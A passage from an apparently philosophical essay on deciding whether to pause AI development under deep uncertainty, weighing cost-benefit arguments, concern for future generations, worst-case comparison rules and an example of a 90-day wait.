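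One reply is that governments can justify action without appealing to the far future. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They add that democratic governments can't base policy on the standard argument from future generations, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Jones also puts no value on future generations in calculating the figure of 15.8% of GDP. This is a good answer for a finance ministry, but it doesn't satisfy someone who thinks the far future matters most, because it leaves out what they consider the larger part of the consequences.

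That person might set aside only the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. It is hard to choose which effects to set aside, since different groupings can favor different acts. Someone with a special moral concern for people alive now has a reason to decide based on the effects on those people. Someone who claims to value everyone equally needs a different reason, and it doesn't seem to be enough that near-term effects are easier to estimate.

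Another option is a less permissive rule, such as comparing worst cases, but both pausing and not pausing have alarming worst cases. It is more useful to ask why the set of distributions is so wide. In the running example, adding one estimate for other routes to catastrophe lowered the top of the range from 76% to about 11%. A forecaster who feels clueless about a pause may likewise never have estimated how likely a rival is to overtake, or how much worse that would be. Those estimates would be rough, but they might rule out some of the distributions that leave the choice open.

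Even a very permissive rule excludes some options. If two versions of a 90-day wait would have the same effects on safety and on rival countries, but one also delays medical research that poses no danger, that version is worse under every distribution.
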